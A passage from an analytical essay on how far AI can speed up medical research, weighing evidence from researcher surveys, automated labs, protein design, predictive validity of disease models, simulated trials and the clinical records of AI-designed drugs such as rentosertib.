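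Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to apply the factors to projects they had led. The projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the example, and 52 of those months were cognitive work. By the same formula, thinking 100 times faster would cut such a project to about 20 months. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought a hundredfold speed-up was too high. Seven of eight thought the same about forming hypotheses, and seven of eight thought the factor of 25 was too high for carrying out experiments. They were more open to large gains in paperwork, where four of seven found a hundredfold speed-up plausible for ethical approval and four of eight found it plausible for writing papers.

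One of the eight wrote that "the blood sampling of 200 individuals" takes a set amount of time. Another had studied the effect of an intervention after three months, so the experiment could not have been shorter. Asked about other limits on the gains, all eight rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools and findings as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. Few worried about the need for humans to set the direction of research.

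Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that eight people are too few to establish much. They also warn that published speed-ups probably overrepresent the successes, and that their formula leaves out the overlapping tasks and idle time in real projects. They deliberately excluded changes to the research itself, such as replacing animal experiments with simulations or using AI to choose fewer and better experiments. Such changes could shorten the three months they treat as fixed, which would make the overall speed-up larger than they estimate. Their estimate is best read as what happens if scientists keep doing the same experiments and AI speeds up all the other work.

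### AI in real laboratories

Some laboratories already let AI run whole cycles of experiments. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička 2026), a review of AI in scientific discovery, describes ChemAgents, a system in which a language model reads the literature, designs experiments, operates laboratory equipment and uses the results to plan the next step. It used data from 100 automated experiments to find the best composition for a catalyst made from five metals. The drug company Recursion has a robotic laboratory that performs millions of biological measurements a week and uses AI to analyse them.

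In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who has built AI-run virtual laboratories, says that automated laboratories can still do only limited kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry. These laboratories can be extremely expensive, and animal work is much harder to automate. In medicine, the experiments with the longest waits, those in animals and patients, are also the ones that robots are least able to take over.

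People still do the bench work with other AI systems. Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that read papers, propose hypotheses and criticise one another's ideas. Human experts then choose what to test. According to Jedlička, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them worked against the disease in cell cultures. It also proposed how bacteria pass on genetic material relevant to antibiotic resistance, and a separate human-led project confirmed this.

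Robin, a similar system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It analysed hundreds of papers in about 30 minutes, a task its developers estimate would have taken people 294 hours. It then suggested two compounds, the existing drug ripasudil and a newer candidate, and both gave encouraging results in cells.

The 294 hours are about seven weeks of full-time work, a big saving at the start of a project. But the disease progresses over years, and a trial would have to follow patients long enough to see a difference in their eyes. The results are good evidence that AI can now find ideas worth testing, including in hypothesis generation, where seven of the eight researchers had doubted a hundredfold gain. Because a result in a dish is an early step, they are only weak evidence about the speed of medicine. In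 *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman cites the same two systems as examples of work that took hours instead of weeks or months, but still expects no general speed-up of science for now.

Zitnik writes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but that examples of the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis are still often anecdotal. To run this cycle, an AI system has to learn over days to months from results that are few, noisy and delayed.

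### Proteins designed by a general model

In protein design, one round of laboratory work can give a fairly clear answer. A designer proposes a protein, a laboratory makes it, and a test shows whether it sticks to its target. In 2025, OpenAI described its work with the company Retro Biosciences, which used a specialised model to redesign proteins that reprogramme cells. OpenAI warned that computer-based tests of protein models are often of limited value, because it is unclear whether better scores lead to more useful proteins.

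In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory results for GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model. It designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates for testing, so GPT-6.2 wasn't solely responsible for the result. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9%) showed binding, including at least one for each target.

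The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, had reported 19%. The two figures come from separate experiments and are only roughly comparable, but they don't suggest that a general model now does better than the specialised ones at this task. OpenAI's model did better in a second experiment, where it redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies and 128 of 182 new sequences (70%) bound their targets. This problem was easier because the model started from antibodies that already worked.

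At a success rate of 11%, a batch of 20 designs has about a 90% chance of containing at least one that binds, assuming every design has the same independent chance. At 1%, the batch would need about 230 designs to have the same chance. Better design therefore saves a lot of money. It also saves time if the laboratory would otherwise have needed several batches one after another, but it doesn't make a single batch faster. Binding is only the first requirement for a drug, which must also reach the right tissue, do something useful there and be safe.

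### Help for people at the bench

Most laboratory work is still done by hand, and AI advice may not help much if the person doing it lacks practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

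This trial is stronger evidence than most of the published speed-ups, because random assignment rules out that better workers chose to use AI. However, newer models are much more capable, and an experienced biologist may get more out of the same advice than a novice. The lack of a statistically significant result also doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The trial mainly shows that a model's knowledge of biology did not automatically give the novices who used it skill at the bench.

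### More ideas than laboratories can test

The broadest evidence on working scientists comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It surveyed 637 scientists across many fields in the US and UK, and analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

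Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week means doing the same work about 1.2 times as fast, well short of the doubling that Hebenstreit and colleagues assumed for current AI, even before counting the waiting time. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

In the same survey, about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, over the previous two years. While 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, about 25% said it had shrunk. These answers are consistent with AI speeding up the early stages of research more than the later ones.

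They don't prove it, though. The scientists estimated their own savings, and recruiting them through online panels may have overrepresented frequent AI users. Only 7% rarely or never used AI, which leaves few to compare the others with. A backlog can also grow because money for experiments has run short. Google, which sells AI, has an interest in the result too, although a growing backlog is unlikely to be the finding it would most want to advertise.

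Generating ideas faster can lengthen the wait to test them. Suppose a laboratory has 12 ideas a year and can test ten, so its backlog grows by two a year. If AI doubles the number of ideas to 24 and the laboratory still tests ten, the backlog grows by 14 a year. After three years it has grown by 42 ideas, which adds more than four years to the wait for a new idea if the laboratory tests them in the order they arrive. The extra ideas help only if the laboratory can pick out the better ones and drop the rest.

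Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that as the cost of producing a hypothesis approaches zero, physical testing will stay expensive unless somebody invests heavily in scientific infrastructure, and a large backlog will move to the laboratory. Clinical trials also need volunteers. If AI finds treatments for ever narrower groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from, and recruitment could take longer than it does now. This won't affect every targeted treatment, because a drug aimed at exactly the right patients may also have a larger effect size and need a smaller trial.

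### What becomes scarce when thinking is cheap

DeBardeleben calls this change the "scarcity inversion". He asks what would limit science if AI became better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work done through a computer. He names four limits: choosing which questions deserve attention, getting access to the physical world, working out which claims the evidence supports, and having an institution that can decide what to do and take responsibility for it.

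His example is a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations narrow these to 40. Researchers choose six to make, but the measuring instruments are available for only two. Proposing 100,000 compositions instead might improve the two that get tested, but researchers still couldn't test more than two.

DeBardeleben argues that AI can improve the analysis behind a choice but can't supply a measurement that nobody has made, and that authority and public legitimacy have to come from an institution. He is answering an objection he raises himself, that if AI makes ideas easier to produce, it should make choosing and checking easier too, because both are largely reasoning.

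The reply is convincing about physical access but much less so about choosing experiments. If AI becomes good at picking the most informative experiment, good choices will no longer be scarce, and a laboratory will also need fewer measurements. In AI research, the best models already choose experiments more efficiently than human experts. DeBardeleben's evidence that choosing will remain difficult comes from current systems. In one test of whether language models could rank scientific hypotheses, even the better of two methods was far from reliable, and the test used hypotheses that had already been published. That evidence is fair for AI today, but his argument is about AI that surpasses people at this kind of work.

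DeBardeleben's better argument is that all the candidates might share the same mistake. An AI system might rank 10,000 proposals very well on the available evidence, yet every experiment could be wasted because all the proposals rest on one false assumption about how the disease works. Asking several AI models may not help if they learned from the same papers. He therefore suggests that laboratories reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of their work. A system that relied on those assumptions would rank these experiments low, and in biology it could take months or years to find out that they were worth running.

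## What reasoning cannot supply: missing data, chaos and poor models of disease

Even a laboratory that never waits for its instruments will face questions it can't answer from its data. Two patients may have the same kind of tumour, the same mutations and the same medical history, yet a drug may shrink one tumour and do nothing to the other. If 60% of patients with this record respond, the best possible prediction is that every such patient will respond, and it will be wrong 40% of the time. That 40% is irreducible error, the error that no reasoning can remove given the available data.

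A blood test that tells the two patients apart would reduce the error, perhaps to zero. When data are missing, researchers therefore need to measure more, and intelligence helps mainly by working out what to measure. In a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow quickly, better measurement helps only a little and better reasoning hardly at all. Sometimes there are plenty of data, but they come from mice or cells that respond differently from patients. More of the same data then makes researchers more confident of a wrong answer. They need a better model of the disease, which intelligence may help them design, but only results in patients can show that it is better.

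### Data that nobody collected

Amodei gives an example of missing data from his own work measuring many proteins at once. The measurements didn't show which type of cell a protein came from, where in the cell it was, or what stage of its life the cell had reached. Very different samples can produce the same readings, so no analyst, however intelligent, can distinguish them using the readings alone.

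Mahajan works at Noetik, a company that uses AI to match cancer drugs to patients, and says in the interview *AI After Drug Development* that data from people are the hardest to get. Researchers running a trial may take a piece of each patient's tumour, measure the one or two molecules they care about and throw the rest away. Mahajan would most like a map showing the position of every protein in a tumour, like a photograph with 20,000 colours instead of three. Such a map is probably either impossible to make today or enormously expensive.

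Some of the lost data can be recovered. The company Artera AI obtained stored specimens from other companies' Phase 3 prostate cancer trials and used them to develop a test that predicts who will respond to hormone-blocking treatment. The US drug regulator approved the test. Mahajan suspects the hard part was persuading so many companies to share.

Better analysis can also make new measurements possible. Recursion, the drug company with the robotic laboratory, used to stain its cells with dyes before photographing them, which usually meant killing them. It found that its AI models did just as well with images of undyed cells, so it dropped the dyes and can now watch living cells change over days or weeks. This is a small example of Amodei's reply to the complaint that AI can only analyse the data it gets.

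AI that learns from published research also learns from findings that are wrong. *Managing risks in drug discovery*, a 2016 review, reports that an attempt to reproduce 53 landmark cancer studies succeeded for only six. In a separate check of 57 drug projects, more than two-thirds had major discrepancies with the published results. According to the review, "reproducibility" has no settled definition, so these figures are rough. A careful person or AI can discount a paper with a tiny sample or an implausible result, but can't deduce what a properly run experiment would have found.

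### How small errors grow

Chaos is easier to understand with numbers. Take a temperature forecast that starts with an error of 0.1 degrees. The error doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once it reaches 6.4 degrees. That takes six doublings, so the forecast lasts six days. With a thermometer 1,000 times as precise, the forecast lasts about 16 days. In general:

extra time = doubling time × log₂(improvement in precision)

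Making the starting measurement a thousand times more accurate extends a forecast by about the time its error takes to double ten times, however long each doubling takes, because 2 multiplied by itself ten times is 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement extends it by the same amount again. Even a forecaster with perfect equations and unlimited computing power would face this limit, because the equations magnify the error in the starting measurement.

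Much of the body dampens small differences instead. If one person's blood sugar rises slightly higher than another's after a meal, insulin normally brings both back towards the same level. But some disease processes magnify small events. A mutation in a single cell can start a tumour, which reaches about a billion cells after 30 doublings, and nobody can predict decades ahead which cell will start one.

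Doctors seldom need that kind of prediction. A meteorologist can say with great confidence that July in London will be warmer than January, without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day next July. Similarly, a clinical trial tests whether a treatment improves the average outcome. Mahajan makes a related point about what he calls biology's "knobs". Some antibiotics jam machinery that exists only in bacteria, and they work without anyone forecasting the course of the infection. Cancer has fewer knobs because its cells are nearly identical to healthy ones and can evolve resistance to a drug.

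Chaos therefore probably limits predictions about who will fall ill, and when, much more than it limits the search for treatments. A disease can be very complicated without being chaotic. After a cancer drug fails, researchers often publish papers trying to explain why a few patients responded anyway. Mahajan says these papers rarely produce useful insights, but he believes a computer could eventually learn to predict such responses. If he is right, much of the error that now looks irreducible comes from missing data or inadequate analysis.

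### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks intelligence has an upper limit and that people are already fairly close to it. In posts from March 2026, which Noah Smith quotes on the blog Noahpinion, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio is how efficiently a thinker turns experience into knowledge that works in new situations. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, which hardly matters once the ball is nearly spherical. Chollet grants that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but says people can get most of these from tools.

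In medicine, the argument would be that the results of a 200-patient trial contain a limited amount of information. If a good statistician already extracts 95% of it, a perfect one can extract only about 5% more.

One objection is that a thinker can be close to the limit for some problems and far from it for others. Towell argues in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that evolution fitted human minds to problems with only a few variables. People can write down 500 variables but can think about only around seven at once, so they miss any pattern that appears only when all 500 are considered together. Towell's example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on interactions among all its parts, and people had tried for decades to predict it with the help of computers. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder,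 Wyder and colleagues, 2026) also questions whether human intelligence is general.

Towell also relies on a theorem that no method of learning is best across all possible problems. The theorem is weak support, because those problems include an enormous number with no pattern, which nobody needs to solve. AlphaFold is much better evidence. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is a human tool because people built it, but if every AI system counts as a human tool, the ceiling on human intelligence does little to limit how fast medicine could progress.

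In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think few real tasks are like chess, where human limitations matter enough for AI to far outperform people. In many other tasks, they say, irreducible error is high and people already perform close to the best possible level. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections.

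In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes limits on computing, as in chess, limits inherent in the task, as in writing, and limits on knowledge, as in medical research. On this account, medicine is held back mostly by missing data and little by a ceiling on intelligence. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later companion to the essay, adds that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so an AI couldn't remove them by improving its own design.

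### Smith's replies

Smith accepts that people may be close to a ceiling, and suggested something similar a year before Chollet did. He still gives three reasons to expect large gains from AI.

Anyone with enough money can build another data centre and run more copies of an AI, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. In medicine, more copies can do more reasoning but don't add patients or laboratories, so the bottlenecks that Benjamin Jones described still limit progress.

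Smith also thinks AI could collect tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people use but can't write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, no one at Zeiss knows the whole method, because it consists of countless small tricks known to different members of staff. Cameras and sensors could record what workers do, and AI could combine the tricks and suggest improvements. Biology laboratories have plenty of tacit knowledge too, and some published findings may be hard to reproduce because the paper left out an essential trick.

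The third reply is the most relevant to disease. Smith suggests that some regularities, which he calls "cloud laws", are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but orderly enough for AI to learn and use. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human language and made little progress. Language models then learned to use language fluently without anyone finding those rules. Some diseases may follow similar laws.

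However, language models learned from trillions of words and AlphaFold from about 170,000 protein structures, while a cancer trial may have 200 patients. If a patient's response depends on combinations of hundreds of variables, 200 patients are far too few to reveal how, unless researchers already know a lot about the biology. There could be a cloud law for pancreatic cancer that AI is capable of learning, but it would stay undiscovered until somebody collected the data.

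### What AI has done since

Chollet designed a series of puzzles called ARC to test how well people and machines learn from a few examples. Towell, while disagreeing with him, conceded that people scored about 85% and AI systems far less, but that comparison is out of date. In ARC Prize's results for November 2026, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the second version of the test. On the third, it scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. But people can solve all of the third version's puzzles, so a perfect score can't show whether ability above the human level is possible.

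*TasteVal* is more informative. The best AI model it tested chose experiments more efficiently than the human experts did. The experts were apparently not close to the limit of how well one can choose an experiment from a few noisy results, although people are supposed to be near the limit in this kind of judgement.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the most useful test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting. It scores forecasts by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, scored 0.081 after an adjustment for difficulty, and the best AI model scored 0.101. The models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026.

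*ai is not normal technology*, a critique from 2026, argues that events have already disproved, or soon will disprove, the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion. That seems premature for forecasting, because Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, and matching them is consistent with that. Their prediction will look right if the models stop improving near 0.08 and wrong if they reach 0.05.

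We could not infer much about drugs from a limit on forecasting elections. Nearly nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials fail, although experts chose all of them. Better-chosen laboratory tests might have caught many of those failures, so the failure rate may be reducible.

### Why a slightly better test can beat ten times as many compounds

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) measures the predictive validity of a laboratory or animal test as the correlation between its results and results in patients. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks compounds in the same order as results in patients do, while 0 means it gives no information about those results.

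They modelled drug discovery as a filter. Each compound has a score on the laboratory test and a true score in patients, and both follow a bell curve. The company develops only the compounds with the highest test scores. The table gives a small example in which 1% of all compounds would succeed in patients, and shows the chance that a chosen compound is one of them.

| Correlation between test and patients | Best 1 in 1,000 chosen | Best 1 in 10,000 chosen | Best 1 in 100,000 chosen |
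| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 91% | 98% |

A company that uses a test with a correlation of 0.4 and tests 1,000 compounds for each one it develops has a 14% chance of success. Testing ten times as many compounds raises the chance to 21%, while improving the correlation to 0.5 raises it to 23%. With a very poor test, improving the correlation from 0.2 to 0.3 helps more than testing a hundred times as many compounds.

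The reason is that extreme scores become only slightly more extreme as the number of compounds grows. The top thousandth of compounds score about 3.4 standard deviations above average on the laboratory test, and the top ten-thousandth about 4.0. To get the expected score in patients, we multiply by the correlation:

- With the original test, 0.4 × 3.4 gives about 1.35.
- With ten times as many compounds, 0.4 × 4.0 gives about 1.6.
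- With the better test, 0.5 × 3.4 gives about 1.7.

A compound needs a score of 2.3 in patients to succeed, so most of the chosen compounds still fail in all three cases.

Using several weaker tests is a poor substitute for using one good one. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of compounds would succeed and each test passes the top tenth. With one test that has a correlation of 0.9 with results in patients, a company has to screen 14 compounds for every good one it finds. With two tests at 0.7 it has to screen 33, and with three at 0.6 it needs 70, because the weaker tests wrongly reject more of the good compounds. A second test can even make decisions worse if its results agree closely with the first test's but poorly with results in patients.

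Scannell and Bosley use this to explain why drug research became less productive while its tools improved. Researchers tend to find cures for diseases with good laboratory models and then stop working on those diseases, which leaves the ones with poor models. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery*, a 2023 review, reports that only about a third of highly cited animal research led to randomised trials in people. It also reports that, despite heavy investment, there is no evidence that animal results in stroke carry over to patients.

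The mathematics is sound, but the historical explanation is a hypothesis, because nobody has measured how the average validity of disease models changed between 1950 and 2010. Validity is hard to measure because doing so would require giving people many compounds, including bad ones. The comparison also leaves out cost. Testing ten times as many compounds may be cheap, while for some diseases nobody knows how to raise the correlation by 0.1.

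### How better thinking could raise validity

One method is to combine models that are wrong for different reasons. If four tests each correlate at 0.4 with results in patients and their errors are unrelated, their average score correlates at 0.66. In the example with the best 1 in 1,000, that raises the chance of success from 14% to about 44%. If all four tests make the same errors, the average is no better than a single test.

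Scannell told Lubroth that this reasoning led him to co-found Etheros, a company working on degenerative brain diseases. Its compounds had helped in 12 blinded, placebo-controlled studies in mice, rats, pigs and macaques, with conditions ranging from spinal damage to normal ageing. He calls this "uncorrelated wrongness". He has a financial interest in the company, and the compounds have not yet been shown to work in people.

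An AI system that has read the whole literature might be good at finding such combinations, or at noticing that a popular mouse model has failed to predict the effects of every approved drug. Neither task needs a new laboratory technique, which fits Amodei's view that intelligence can find ways around missing data. Scannell thinks an important obstacle is that developing better models doesn't pay. Once a company publishes early trial results, its rivals can pursue the same target without paying for the model that identified it. Academics rarely build careers by testing how well mouse models predict the effects of drugs.

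### AlphaFold and simulated cells

AlphaFold could replace an experiment because it had a large set of reliable answers to learn from, and a laboratory can check its predictions directly. Mahajan says designers of binding proteins used to generate hundreds of thousands of random candidates, run each one through AlphaFold and keep those with the best confidence scores. BindCraft, a newer program, makes much of that work unnecessary.

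But the shape of a protein doesn't show whether blocking it will help a patient. In Scannell and Bosley's terms, these programs mostly let a company consider more and better compounds for a target. The company still has to choose the target using evidence from cells, animals and human genetics.

Simulated cells are meant to help with that choice by predicting how a cell's gene activity will change if researchers switch a gene on or off or add a drug. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders (2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods. In one test, the models had to predict the effect of changing two genes at once, while the simple method added the measured effects of changing each gene alone. None of the seven models beat the simple methods. Developers have since trained models on much more data from altered cells, so this result applies to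 the models of early 2025 and does not show that the approach can't work.

Even a perfect simulation of a cell predicts results in patients no better than the cell does. If a cell line has a correlation of 0.4 with patients, a program that reproduces it exactly also has a correlation of 0.4. A more realistic program might have a correlation of 0.8 with the cell line. If its errors are unrelated to results in patients, its correlation with patients is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. Because simulations are cheap, the company could screen 100,000 compounds for each one it develops instead of 1,000, but its chance of success would rise only from 14% to about 17%.

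### Simulated patients

Simulating patients who don't get the new drug is easier. Unlearn.AI uses records from earlier trials to predict how people with a disease such as Alzheimer's would have fared without treatment. If those predictions correlate at 0.5 with actual outcomes, a trial that adjusts for them needs about 25% fewer patients, though it still has to follow them for just as long.

Predicting the effect of a new drug is much harder, because no patient has taken it yet. Mahajan says a whole human cannot yet be simulated on a computer. Noetik has a narrower aim, to predict from a tumour which patients will respond to a drug. Mahajan puts the failure rate of cancer drugs at 95% and would count a fall to 70% as success. Six times as many drugs would then succeed from the same number of candidates, but he says it is not obvious that any company of this kind has achieved results yet.

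Some companies already sell simulated trials. According to BiopharmaTrend's *Companies applying AI to de-risk clinical trials*, QuantHealth trains its models on hundreds of millions of patient records. The company has published simulations of trials in bowel disease and high cholesterol. But when a trial's results are already public, it is hard to be sure they did not influence the model.

Predictions made in advance are a better test. In July 2026, the Danish start-up BioinvestGPT sent the news agency Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials. *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026) reports that six of those trials had results by October, and five matched the forecasts.

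| Treatment | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Del-desiran, for a muscular dystrophy | No significant benefit | Missed its goal |
| Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine | Success | Success |
| Wainua, for heart disease | Weak benefit | Weak benefit |
| Ziltivekimab, for heart disease | Failure of its first trial | Failure |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | Success | Success |
| Pelacarsen, for heart disease | Success | Failure |

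The forecast for del-desiran is the most impressive, because investors expected a better result. Novartis's chief executive had predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year, and the company's shares fell 11% when the trial failed. With pelacarsen, BioinvestGPT's co-founder said the company "got the mechanism wrong" because its model left out inherited differences in the size of the particle that the drug targets. More computing power would not have supplied that missing variable.

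Six forecasts are too few to establish much. Someone tossing a coin would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time. Four of the six treatments disappointed, so someone who predicted disappointment every time would have got four right. A fair assessment would also need to include every forecast the company made and compare the forecasts with those of experienced analysts.

BioinvestGPT has also predicted that two Phase 3 trials of Biogen's litifilimab in lupus will fail, along with Phase 2 trials of Takeda's zasocitinib in two bowel diseases. Takeda's head of research replied that AI is not close to making definitive predictions. A Biogen executive pointed out that only two biologic drugs have won approval for lupus, so a model trained on past trials may be biased toward predicting failure. Most drugs fail in Phase 2 anyway, so correctly predicting failure there would add less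 to BioinvestGPT's record than correctly predicting an unexpected success.

QuantHealth's chief medical officer asks whether it is still ethical to put patients through a trial that will most likely fail. If the forecasts become reliable, cancelling such trials would spare patients and free up money for better drugs. But companies would still have to run some of the trials that the models predict will fail, because otherwise nobody would collect the data needed to show when a model has wrongly rejected a good drug.

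## How AI-designed drugs have fared in human trials

Companies have been testing AI-designed drugs in people since at least 2020. The drugs appear to pass Phase 1 more often than conventional drugs, and Phase 2 about as often. But these rates are based on few drugs and depend on what counts as an AI-designed drug.

### What counts as AI-designed

The FDA does not classify drugs by whether AI helped to discover them, and companies use terms such as "AI-designed" loosely, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a consultancy's survey. The term can mean that AI chose the target, designed the molecule or found a new use for an existing compound. In the strictest sense, it means that AI both chose the target and designed the molecule.

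The best-known count is much broader. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015 (*How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, 2024). According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, these included vaccines, old drugs with new uses, and compounds for which AI might only have identified the target.

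IntuitionLabs cites two newer counts. An analysis presented at a cancer conference in 2026 found 117 drugs from 63 companies, while an industry tracker found more than 173. The conference analysis listed only eight drugs that had completed Phase 2, although Jayatunga's team had Phase 2 results for ten by the end of 2023. The two analyses presumably used different definitions, since the total number of drugs that have completed Phase 2 can't fall.

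Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine, which uses AI to choose targets in each patient's tumour, has succeeded in Phase 3 and counts as AI-designed under a loose definition. Its trial was one of those that BioinvestGPT forecast correctly. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, call the vaccine perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, but say this use has more to do with decisions for individual patients than with drug development in general. No drug that meets the strictest definition appears to have completed Phase 3.

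### Success rates by phase

The table compares Jayatunga's results with two estimates for drugs in general. The historical range comes from the 2026 review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, and the last column comes from Sertkaya and colleagues' averages.

| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | 95% confidence interval | Historical range | Sertkaya and colleagues |
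| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68% to 97% | 40% to 65% | 60% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12% to 74% | about 40% | 36% |

The gap in Phase 1 is probably too large to be luck. If each drug had a 60% chance of success, the chance of at least 21 of 24 succeeding would be about 1 in 300. But the AI companies may have picked easier problems. According to the review, Andreas Bender, who studies AI in drug discovery, and colleagues argue that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where unexpected safety problems are less likely. In an earlier analysis, *AI in small-molecule drug discovery*, Jayatunga, Xie and colleagues found that more than 60% of the targets AI companies had disclosed belonged to well-known classes. This is weak support, because only about a quarter of the programmes gave detailed target information.

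*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that many of the results also came from the companies themselves rather than from independent registries. A company has much more reason to announce a success than to publicise a drug it drops.

Ten results are too few to show that AI makes no difference in Phase 2. Four or fewer successes would happen about 17% of the time if the true success rate were 60%, but only about 3% of the time if AI had doubled the usual rate to 72%. So the early AI drugs probably did not have a huge advantage, but they could have had a moderate one. About half of the trials were in cancer, where drugs fail more often than average, and this could hide a small advantage.

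A higher Phase 1 success rate is still useful. With Sertkaya and colleagues' rates for the later stages, raising Phase 1 success from 60% to 88% raises a drug's overall chance of approval from about 12.5% to about 18%. According to ProMarket, Jayatunga's team also assumed that Phase 3 success would stay at its historical rate, and concluded that the net effect was positive but modest. If success rates in the later phases don't change, each approval would still require the same number of Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials.

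### Rentosertib and zasocitinib

Rentosertib is the most important case so far because AI both chose its target and designed the molecule. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to analyse tissue from patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. The system proposed blocking a protein called TNIK, then generated and refined molecules to do so. The review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* says this took about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years.

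Insilico tested rentosertib in a 12-week Phase 2a trial (a small, early Phase 2 trial) with 71 patients at 21 sites in China. The patients were split into four groups of 17 or 18, three on different dosing schedules and one on a placebo. Insilico mainly wanted to test safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group.

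The trial's report in *Nature Medicine* (2025) gives 95% confidence intervals of 11 to 186 mL for the high dose and −116 to 76 mL for the placebo, so the drug's true advantage could be anything from slightly below zero to about 250 mL. The result is encouraging, and *Redefining drug discovery* notes that the effect grew with the dose, but it doesn't establish that the drug works. Approved drugs for the disease only slow the loss of lung capacity, so a real increase would be remarkable.

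In July 2026, Insilico registered a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib with about 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment, due to start at the end of August. Even if every patient joined within a year, the last would not finish treatment until about September 2028. The drug entered Phase 1 in 2021, so its trials will have taken at least seven years. By these figures, AI saved roughly three years at the start and little or nothing afterwards.

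Zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis drug, is closer to approval. It beat an approved rival in a Phase 3 trial in June 2026. IntuitionLabs reports that the FDA accepted Takeda's application in September and is due to decide in the first quarter of 2027. The companies Nimbus and Schrödinger began designing the molecule around 2016 with a method that uses physics to calculate how tightly a compound will bind to its target, and it is debatable whether this method counts as AI. They also chose a target that researchers had already validated, so approval would be good evidence that computers can help design better molecules, but not that AI can find better targets.

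GB-0895 is an antibody for severe asthma that Generate:Biomedicines engineered with AI. It blocks a protein that an approved asthma drug already blocks. After a Phase 1 trial in 96 patients, the company announced two Phase 3 trials with about 1,600 patients, and the first began in December 2025. The antibody's half-life of about 89 days could mean fewer injections, which would benefit patients even though AI discovered nothing new about asthma.

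### Recursion, Verge and other setbacks

REC-994 was an existing compound that Recursion identified as a possible treatment for clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain. It proved safe in a Phase 2 trial, but there was little evidence that it worked (Fortune, 2025). Lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on a placebo. The trial divided only 62 patients among three groups, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. Longer follow-up did not confirm the benefit.

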